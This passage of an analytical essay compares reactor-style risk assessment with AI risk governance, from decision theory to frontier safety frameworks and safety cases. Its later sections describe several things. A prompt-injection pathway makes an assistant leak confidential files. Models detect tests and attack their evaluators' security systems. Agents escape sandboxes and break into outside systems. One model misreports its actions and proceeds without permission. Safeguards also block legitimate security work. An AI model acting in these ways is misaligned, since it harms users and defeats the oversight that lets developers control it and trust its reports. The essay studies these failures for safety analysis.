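**Expected value** means choosing the option with the best average outcome. This favors running at full power if the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion and the trial if it is one in a million, with the preference changing at about one in 80 million. The choice therefore depends on which expert estimate is used. At one in 100 million, the rule would still risk everyone alive to save an average of 20 more lives than the trial. It is also open to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens a harm so enormous that paying him seems justified even if the threat is absurdly unlikely to be real. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which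 argues that larger possible harms deserve attention at lower probabilities, replies that this problem does not arise when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

**Maximin** means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following it means canceling, because the trial could kill 100 people and canceling kills nobody. This would hold even if the chance that the danger is real were one in a trillion trillion, so following the rule would mean giving up 900 lives to avoid a loss that will almost certainly never happen.

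**A cap on the probability of disaster** would forbid running at full power if that probability exceeded, say, one in 10 million. Whether the risk is under the cap again depends on which experts are right. A cap also leaves out the benefit of taking the risk. If an asteroid had a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity, the cap would forbid deflecting it with a rocket that had a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity itself. And a hundred laboratories could each stay just under the cap but together create a risk of nearly one in 100,000.

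**A robust rule** compares each option's worst average across the credible estimates. Running at full power could average a loss of 7,000 lives, canceling gains nothing, and the trial saves about 900 on either estimate, so the trial is the best option under this rule. This is the most sensible answer of the four, but someone must decide which estimates are credible. If one expert's estimate of a 95 percent chance of danger is included, the trial could average a loss of 50 lives, and canceling becomes the best option. If every probability from 0 to 1 counts as credible, the robust rule becomes maximin. Curry (2019), writing about climate forecasts, likewise argues that imprecise probabilities are useful only with credible upper and lower bounds.

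### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected value has a further problem if nobody can put a limit on the harm. Suppose a loss of $2^k$, for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on, has a probability of $1/4^k$. Each loss contributes half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the expected loss is 1. If the probability is instead $1/2^k$, each loss contributes 1 and the expected loss is infinite. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme results falls this slowly.

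Weitzman (2008) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ignorance itself produces fat tails, meaning higher probabilities of extreme outcomes. If an analyst knows the exact standard deviation of a quantity that follows a bell curve, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. That chance rises to about one in 270 if the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation from four measurements. More data makes the tail thinner, but never as thin as the bell curve's, and there is very little data on catastrophes.

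Weitzman, a Harvard economist, combined this with the usual assumption that money matters more to people as they get poorer. If consumption is $C$, an extra dollar is worth

$$C^{-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ measures how quickly its value rises. With $\eta = 2$, people reduced to a thousandth of their consumption would value an extra dollar a million times as much. In Weitzman's model this value rises faster than the probability of ruin falls. The expected benefit of protecting the future therefore has no limit, and cost-benefit analysis cannot give a finite answer. He called this the dismal theorem.

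Yale economist William Nordhaus, the theorem's best-known critic, accepted the general concern but emphasized that the result holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion (Nordhaus 2010). An analyst can avoid the result by capping the loss, since even extinction destroys a finite amount. The average loss is then finite but depends on the cap. In the simple example, it is 20 with a cap of about a million ($2^{20}$) and 40 with a cap of about a trillion ($2^{40}$).

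Weitzman (2011) replied that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Those ideas hold up well without an infinite expected loss, because an analyst who cuts off the tail for convenience may still remove most of the expected harm. If climate change, pandemics and asteroids all have infinite expected losses, the theorem gives a government no reason to spend more of its budget on one than on another.

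### Sunstein and the risks of precaution

Governments often express worst-case thinking through the precautionary principle. Its strong form requires whoever creates a possible danger to prove it safe, and regulators may act before anyone has shown that harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, called this version "literally paralyzing", because regulation and inaction both create risks.

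The payoff table shows how the paralysis arises. Suppose the canceled experiment might have led to a vaccine against a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. However unlikely that is, the worst outcome of canceling is then also a loss of 8 billion lives. Delaying for the trial could have the same result, so all three options have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. In practice, people escape this paralysis by noticing only some of the risks. Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls this mistake "system neglect", a failure to consider everything that a regulation will affect.

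Sunstein still supported special precautions when an outcome could be catastrophic, in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). He argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of an enormous loss, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. He also thought regulators should distinguish a risk, whose probability they can estimate, from an uncertainty, whose probability they can't. For irreversible harm, he proposed in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that governments buy an "option" by paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. The small trial in the table is an option of this kind that sacrifices 100 lives.

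*In Harm's Way* (2005), a hostile review in *America*, accused Sunstein of contradicting himself by supporting both nuclear power and precautions against catastrophe. It asked why the industry needed the Price-Anderson limit on its liability if reactor risks were tiny. Sunstein can answer that an accident may be both very unlikely and very large, and that replacing reactors with coal would also kill people. But this answer depends on an estimate of the probability of reactor accidents, so a regulator who applies his principle still faces the dispute over probabilistic risk assessment.

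### Clarke and thinking about what is possible

In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) criticizes modern societies for treating reasoning from probabilities as the only rational kind. He recommends adding "possibilistic" worst-case thinking, which starts from the consequences. In Chicago Distribution Center's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he says that air travelers know a crash is very unlikely, but they also know what will happen if the aircraft gets into serious trouble, and it is reasonable to worry about both. In *Possibilistic thinking*, he adds that large disasters are too few to give a meaningful distribution, and that his approach does not ignore likelihood.

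His comparison of worst-case thinking to buying life insurance weakens his argument, since insurers can sell it at a sensible price only because they have excellent statistics on when people die. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, is a better example. Engineers knew how to prevent the flood, and social scientists knew how many residents would stay behind. Officials did not need to know precisely how often such a flood would occur to plan for those residents. He adds that Katrina could have been worse if the Mississippi had also overflowed.

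As that remark shows, somebody can always add another failure to a worst case. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security expert Schneier (2010) objects that the method can justify avoiding all contact with other people, and he quotes the sociologist Frank Furedi's complaint that it "institutionalizes insecurity". American agencies met the same problem when environmental law required worst-case analyses. Jaffe and colleagues met it in physics, where they could not set a limit on the danger once they allowed "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Possibilistic thinking therefore needs a test of what is possible. A reasonable minimum is to require a named mechanism that fits the known evidence. This requirement distinguishes the strangelet from the dropped pencil.

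### When a worst-case rule is defensible

A worst-case rule is easiest to defend when nobody could recover from the harm. Airlines learned from the Aloha accident and repaired other aircraft, and a company can balance a bad year against good ones. Neither is possible after extinction, so a good average over many imagined repetitions offers little reassurance.

It must also be impossible to show whether the probability is above or below the level at which the decision changes, which in the table is one in 80 million. If every credible estimate were below one in a billion, disagreement about the exact figure would not affect the choice, and ordinary expected value would be enough. If credible estimates fall on both sides of that level, as one in a billion and one in a million do, calculating either one more precisely will not settle the choice.

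Finally, the precaution must not be too burdensome or create a comparable danger. This is usually the easiest condition to check. Kent thought that Brookhaven could have reduced its risk limits substantially through more theoretical work and cautious early experiments before running RHIC at full strength. CERN planned to use about the first thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC to test the model behind its strangelet argument. A few months of such tests would be a small sacrifice even if the danger was probably zero, while a permanent ban on colliders would give up all their benefits because of a mechanism that most physicists think does not exist.

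## The case for estimating AI risks in numbers

Before releasing a new AI model, developers usually test what it can do, for example by counting how many hacking puzzles it solves. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, complain that such a score measures a hazard and not a risk. Suppose two models each solve 60 percent of the puzzles. One company runs its model on its own computers and blocks suspicious requests, while the other lets anyone download its model and change it. Criminals can do much more with the second model. An analyst therefore needs not only the score but also estimates of who would attack, whom they would attack and what would have to go wrong before anyone was hurt.

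### Adapting reactor methods

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) sets out a full procedure for making such estimates. Reactor analysts divide a plant into parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves. A neural network has no comparable parts, so the method had to be adapted.

The analyst instead builds the hazard list from the system's characteristics, which are its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to things like the internet or company files, and the parts of society it could affect. The analyst imagines one characteristic at a time at its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed, and asks what new harm becomes possible. A system can do harm by succeeding at something dangerous, such as planning an attack on a power grid, or by failing at something useful, such as managing a financial market. Wisakanto and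 colleagues expect dangerous successes to cause the larger harms, although most standard tests check for failures.

The analyst then traces pathways from each hazard to a harm, working forward from the hazard as in an event tree and backward from the harm as in a fault tree. For instance, an attacker might plant hidden instructions in a document that a company's AI assistant will read. When an employee asks an ordinary question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends confidential files to the attacker.

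Each pathway gets a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money and other harms. Most likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100 over the period of the assessment. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands to avoid false precision, and they prefer rough estimates of many dangers to exact estimates of a few.

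The bands hide some large differences. A 2 percent chance and a 50 percent chance of killing 500 million people both get the top score of 9. The summary also reports only the highest risk level among the scenarios, whereas a reactor analyst adds the probabilities of scenarios to get the core damage frequency. If ten independent scenarios each have a one-in-200 chance, the chance that at least one happens is about one in 20, but the summary would show the level for one in 200. But when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the procedure uses the highest estimate. It therefore errs toward caution in one step and away from it in another, and the two errors may not cancel out.

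### Three chances multiplied together

To estimate the likelihood of a simple misuse scenario, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply three probabilities:

$$P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse, if it exists}) \times P(\text{harm, if misused})$$

Suppose that the harm is an attack on a power grid that kills at least 700 people within a year. An analyst might use these invented figures:

| Factor | Best estimate | Range |
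|---|---|---|
| The model can give the necessary help | 30% | 10–90% |
| Someone uses it for such an attack | 3% | 1–9% |
| The attack kills at least 700 people | 10% | 2–50% |

The best estimates multiply to 0.0009, or about one in 1,100. Multiplying the low values gives one in 50,000, and multiplying the high values gives about one in 25. If the errors are independent and the analyst is 90 percent confident in each range, the method from the pipe-break example gives a narrower range, from about one in 10,000 to one in 120.

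The calculation so far assumes that the chance of serious harm is the same in every case of misuse. Now suppose that there is a one-in-ten chance that thieves steal the model and publish it. The developer could then no longer block requests or cut off an attacker, so both misuse and serious harm would become more likely:

| | Model stays secure (90%) | Model is stolen (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
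| Chance of misuse | 1% | 21% | 3% |
| Chance of harm, if misused | 5% | 55% | 10% |

The averages are the same as before, but multiplying them gives the wrong answer. The correct calculation treats the two situations separately:

$$0.3 \times \left[(0.9 \times 0.01 \times 0.05) + (0.1 \times 0.21 \times 0.55)\right] = 0.0036$$

or about one in 280, four times the first answer. Theft plays the same part here as the batch of faulty switches that disabled both pumps. The formula itself is sound, because its last factor is the chance of harm *if misused*. Most misuse in this example happens after a theft, so that chance is really 40 percent. An expert who answers 10 percent has averaged over situations in which hardly anyone misuses the model.

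Touzet and colleagues recommend preventing this mistake with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which events change the probability of others. Here, the analyst would draw arrows from theft to both misuse and harm. But the analyst has to think of theft first, and cannot take the figures of 21 and 55 percent from a record of past cases.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

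Without such records, analysts ask experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early study led by Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, points out that the NRC also does this for reactors. Murray's team showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. For each task, the experts estimated how likely attackers would be to complete a particular step of a cyberattack if they had an AI model that could solve it. An analyst can then use a new model's benchmark score to find the experts' probability estimate.

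Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) deals with a danger we have even less experience of. According to Touzet and colleagues, it combines historical studies, expert judgment and forecasts to estimate from test results how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do.

SaferAI later extended the approach to whole attacks, using a procedure described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected damage in dollars a year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. If 100 groups each try 50 times a year, succeed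 2 percent of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $20 million. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, if AI raises each by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million.

The team first used crime statistics and case studies to estimate the damage without useful AI. It then considered two levels of AI capability. The first was the level of the best models in 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the 40 hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark. The second was the level of a hypothetical model that could solve every task in Cybench and in BountyBench, a set of real software vulnerabilities.

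### Nine experts and their simulated colleagues

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two limits. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. A single attack model could require 50 such estimates from each person, and the process took weeks or months.

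The nine experts therefore worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight models, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Claude's own test score had helped to define the level of capability whose danger it was estimating.

For the ransomware model, the team could compare the simulated experts' answers with those of human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large using the human experts' figures. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated estimates may be systematically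 too low. The human experts may also have overestimated the danger.

The human experts disagreed with one another too. They differed more about quantities than about probabilities, and increasingly so as the benchmark tasks became harder. An expert whose estimates are far from the group's should normally state more uncertainty, and some did, but the correlation between distance from the group and stated uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. After the discussion and second round, one expert still gave a value for attacks with AI that was only a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

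In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. Damage from phishing by amateurs rose most, although neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. Damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies fell. The simulated experts' stated reasons were that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The team also attributed the fall to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the original data. If a ransom is $1 million in nine cases out of ten and $20 million in the tenth, the average is $2.9 million. Leaving out the rare large payment cuts that average by about two-thirds, even though attackers are no less dangerous.

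That error is especially worrying in a method meant for catastrophes, which are the rare large losses. The team recommends modeling such losses separately in future and advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Its estimates also use a 2025 level of AI, which is out of date because developers have since released models much better at hacking.

### What the European Code asks for

The European Union has adopted some of the advocates' ideas. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to build scenarios for each major risk, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity.

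The Code lets a developer describe a risk either in numbers, with a probability range and an amount of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer normally defines tiers of risk in advance, with a safety margin. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, but they need not include estimates of risk. A company can therefore follow the Code and still base its decision largely on capability scores, a practice that Touzet and colleagues criticize.

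Under one arrangement proposed in December 2025, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. At that time, published estimates were still largely limited to capabilities. By late 2026, no major developer appears to have published a yearly probability that one of its AI models would cause a stated number of deaths or amount of damage.

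### Attackers learn and systems change

Murray and colleagues found that even ordinary cybercrime is poorly recorded, because criminals rarely report failed attacks and companies often conceal successful ones. There are no records of an AI catastrophe, but developers can collect data on some of the steps that could lead to one, for example by hiring testers to try to get around a model's safeguards. If the testers succeed 30 percent of the time, that figure can go into the calculation much as a pump's failure rate does, but it applies only to those testers and the methods they tried.

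Touzet and colleagues warn against treating a series of phishing attempts like repeated coin tosses, because criminals learn from failure. If every attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, ten attempts have about a 10 percent chance of at least one success. If each failure adds one percentage point to the next attempt's chance, that chance rises to about 43 percent. Defenders learn too, and the nine cyberattack models mostly leave out their response, which could make the estimates too high. Cybercrime is easier to estimate than most deliberate harm because it happens constantly, but an attempt to cause a catastrophe is closer to the sabotage that the *Reactor Safety Study* left out of its numbers.

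AI systems change faster than analysts can study them. A leading OpenAI model solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench puzzles in May 2024, and Claude solved 55 percent in the autumn of 2025. Updates every five years, which Part 53 allows for reactors, would be far too slow. SaferAI's approach partly solves this problem because an analyst can enter a new score without questioning the experts again. The approach stops working once a model solves the whole benchmark, since two models with perfect scores may differ greatly in what they can do.

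The scores may also be too low. A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Wisakanto and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adapt to it. An analyst can include this doubt with the formula for a flawed safety argument. Suppose that a test leaves only a one-in-1,000 chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If there is a 10 percent chance that the test was misleading, and in that case a 30 percent chance that the model has the ability, the overall chance is

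$$(0.9 \times 0.001) + (0.1 \times 0.3) \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percent. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the test, so a company would learn more from improving the test than from repeating it.

Experts have also been poor at predicting when AI will acquire an ability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of the specialists did not expect AI to match such a team before 2030, but when researchers ran the test, they found that an existing model probably already did.

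The specialists were wrong about when AI would reach that level, so multiplying the risk by their probability of it happening soon would have given much too low a figure. Their estimate of what would follow if AI reached that level could still be right. Estimates tied to a test result are therefore safer to rely on than estimates that also depend on a date, although nobody has checked either of the two epidemic figures against experience.

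### Probabilities that nobody writes down

Advocates accept most of these objections. Wisakanto and colleagues say that their risk levels will be imprecise and may not be fully reproducible, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight when they look exact. Advocates reply that companies and regulators have to decide anyway. A developer that calls a danger "implausible" and releases its model has still judged its probability, but a critic cannot tell whether it meant one in 100 or one in a million. If the developer writes down each step of its estimate, an outsider can object, for example, that its figure for theft is ten times too low.

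This is a good argument for publishing the reasoning, but it does less to show that the final figure is reliable. Releasing a model implies only that the company believes the risk is below some rough limit. Suppose that a release would bring society $1 billion of benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A company that weighs average outcomes would release the model only if it believed the chance of catastrophe was below one in 1,000, but it would not need a more exact figure. In the power-grid example, the range before considering theft ran from one in 10,000 to one in 120. That range includes one in 1,000, so the calculation would not settle whether to release the model.

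The numbers are more useful for choosing precautions. In the same example, preventing theft would reduce the risk from about one in 280 to one in 6,700, a cut of 96 percent. As with the third pump train, an error that changed both figures by the same factor would not affect that percentage. The percentage would change if the analyst had misjudged how much theft contributes to the risk, but a security expert can dispute that judgment without first agreeing on the total risk.

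## The case for worst-case standards for AI

A company can also choose safeguards for an AI model without estimating any of these probabilities. It identifies an ability that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, assumes the model has it unless tests clearly show otherwise, and protects the model accordingly. Reactor designers similarly assume that a pipe will break and design the plant to cope. Several leading AI developers have adopted rules of this kind, but their newest models in 2025 and 2026 made those rules harder to apply.

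### Assuming the ability is there

Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, at which OpenAI must act. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

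In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks with a browser and other tools. OpenAI rates a system High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, the company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but rated it High as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-5* gives the same reason for rating the company's next main model High. In the commentary *Risky Business*, NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without proof. By December the company was assuming that its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025).

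The rule had a harder test in August 2026, when OpenAI was developing GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target from a general instruction. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Astra reaching this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and many of those tasks were still on hold eleven days later.

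Further tests supported the precaution. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). If the company had waited for that evidence before acting, it would have spent another 25 days developing the model under weaker controls. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections and planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

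"Cannot rule out" has the same weakness as "credible" in reactor safety, because it conceals a judgment of probability. A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out an ability has chosen some probability as its cut-off, but outsiders don't know whether it is 1 percent or 20 percent.

A threshold also protects nobody unless the company will stop when it can't meet the requirements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that early policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt in that case. Its new Responsible Scaling Policy relies on published plans for safety work and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the danger from its models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported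 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The best argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may reach the same ability first, but this also supports a limit that applies to every company. A nuclear utility can't exceed the 2,200 °F limit on fuel cladding temperature even if a rival is about to open a plant, and the rival has to meet the same limit.

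### Guarantees for the gravest harms

Touzet and colleagues want firm guarantees against the most severe harms and probability estimates for the rest. Their case is strongest for disasters that nobody could recover from, where an error in an estimate might never be discovered. But a guarantee requires knowing how the system works. Engineers design a reactor part by part, whereas developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve. This leaves no part-by-part design to check, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe.

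*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a proof might work. A world model predicts how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI will stay within the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI controls the heater on a chemical tank that must stay below 10 bar of pressure. According to the world model, the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar a minute while the heater is on and for three minutes after it goes off. If the AI asks to run the heater for one more minute and the pressure is now $P$, the worst possible result is

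$$P + (4 \times 0.5) = P + 2$$

The verifier therefore allows the request only if $P$ is below 8 bar. Nobody has to understand the AI's reasons or estimate how often it will make a bad request. Like the calculation for a large pipe break, this one uses a model, pessimistic inputs and a limit.

The proof fails if a blocked valve makes the pressure rise faster than the world model allows, or if the AI can affect the tank in another way, such as by changing the pressure reading. Engineers can check both possibilities for a heater. But a general-purpose assistant writes code and advises millions of people. Nobody has an adequate model of everything that might follow, or an agreed mathematical definition of unacceptable harm. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore a practical aim for narrow control systems, but still a research program for the AI systems that cause the most concern.

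### Safety cases before training

Developers who can't prove that a model is safe can still be required to argue that it is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or release. In *Safety Cases*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues also supported the idea but listed open questions about the method.

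*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, although OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

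The case should cover the model's training, the systems that contain it, and the monitoring. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from another team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do, which auditors could check, as they can the Navy's weld records under SUBSAFE.

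The dissenting report is a good idea, because people who have spent months on an argument are badly placed to find its faults. But the report's author and reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, so the same pressure could affect them all. Touzet and colleagues also point out that safety cases do not aim to cover every accident. A team could argue convincingly that a model cannot escape from its test environment without considering that an employee might steal it. Touzet and colleagues think analysts should first map the possible accidents and use the results in the safety case. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model's release would need a separate argument.

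OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes hold back a product, as it did when it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel the release, so the case doesn't show what it would do if a profitable model failed a safety test.

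### Why a model is harder to bound than a reactor

A reactor contains a finite amount of dangerous material. If all 25 tonnes of zirconium in a core reacted with steam, they would produce at most about 1.1 tonnes of hydrogen. An AI model contains no comparable quantity that would cap the harm it could do. Thieves who stole a model could run as many copies as their computers allowed, and the damage would depend on what those copies could reach. A regulator could limit the number of copies or their access to other systems, much as the microreactor proposal limits the mass of fuel, but thieves could ignore those limits.

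The physics of a reactor also stays the same from year to year. Zirconium cladding still reacts with steam as it did in Hobson's furnace, but each generation of AI models may have new abilities and become too capable for the old tests. Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from only 20 newer flaws, each worth five percentage points.

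A ring of cladding does not look for weak spots in the test, while people attacking a model's safeguards do. When OpenAI tested Astra with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a chance of

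$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards might catch the ones that the model accepts. The figure still shows why refusals alone would be a weak barrier against a persistent attacker.

The model itself may also look for a way around a rule. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack, to see whether the models would attack those systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but by the $3/n$ rule, 100 tests without an attempt would show only that the true rate was probably below 3 percent, and even that assumes Astra behaves the same way when it is not being tested. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognize a test and blocking a run if they recognize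 tests too often.

Developers have not agreed on a list of credible accidents either. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Requiring a danger to be measurable can exclude serious ones that no one yet knows how to measure. The *Reactor Safety Study* left out sabotage for a similar reason. In 2025 OpenAI put long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, and the undermining of safeguards on a separate research list, without the same requirements. It handles persuasion outside the framework.

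### When models got out

Developers test dangerous abilities in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, a model in training got past the network controls and used limited internet access to reach a public chatbot. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

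Two incidents are too few to show how often isolation fails, and neither was a catastrophe, but they are enough to show that isolation cannot be assumed to work. An engineer who applied the single-failure criterion would have asked from the start what else would stop the model if the sandbox failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concluded that the company "should not rely on sandboxing alone". OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out, and monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

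These layers help only if they don't share a weakness. A model that is good at finding software flaws might use the same skill against the sandbox and the monitoring system. An analyst who multiplied their failure rates would then repeat the mistake of treating two identical pumps as independent.

The rules also did not adequately cover the situation in the July incident. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but this offers little reassurance because the agents were in an internal test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets California and EU rules, applies to models released outside the company and only in some cases to internal ones. Reactor tests can also be dangerous, and the Chernobyl accident happened during one, but squeezing a ring of cladding does not endanger anyone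 outside the laboratory.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which a model built for long tasks, available to a limited number of staff, failed in ways that existing tests had not covered. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after adding controls. Turning failures into tests is a sensible way to extend a list of accidents, as long as the first failure of each kind is mild.

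### Is the caution excessive?

The precautions have drawbacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and that the new security requirements caused significant delays. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. If a filter blocks a security engineer's request and the engineer finds a flaw a week later as a result, attackers have another week to use it.

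Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind the biology rating more directly, in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the other group. Combining the results for individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about a quarter.

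AI did not turn these novices into competent laboratory workers, as critics of the High rating can fairly point out, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. An 80 percent chance would have required about 630 people. The models it tested are also out of date, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

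The result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to take precautions in July 2025. It shows a problem with "cannot rule out" as a standard, because no trial of a realistic size could rule out every increase. A regulator could decide that increases below 50% are acceptable. If AI appeared to make no difference, a trial would need roughly 370 people to bring the top of the interval down from 2.62 to 1.5. With that threshold, developers would know what evidence would end the precaution, although they might have replaced the model by the time the trial finished.

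### What a list of design-basis accidents would need

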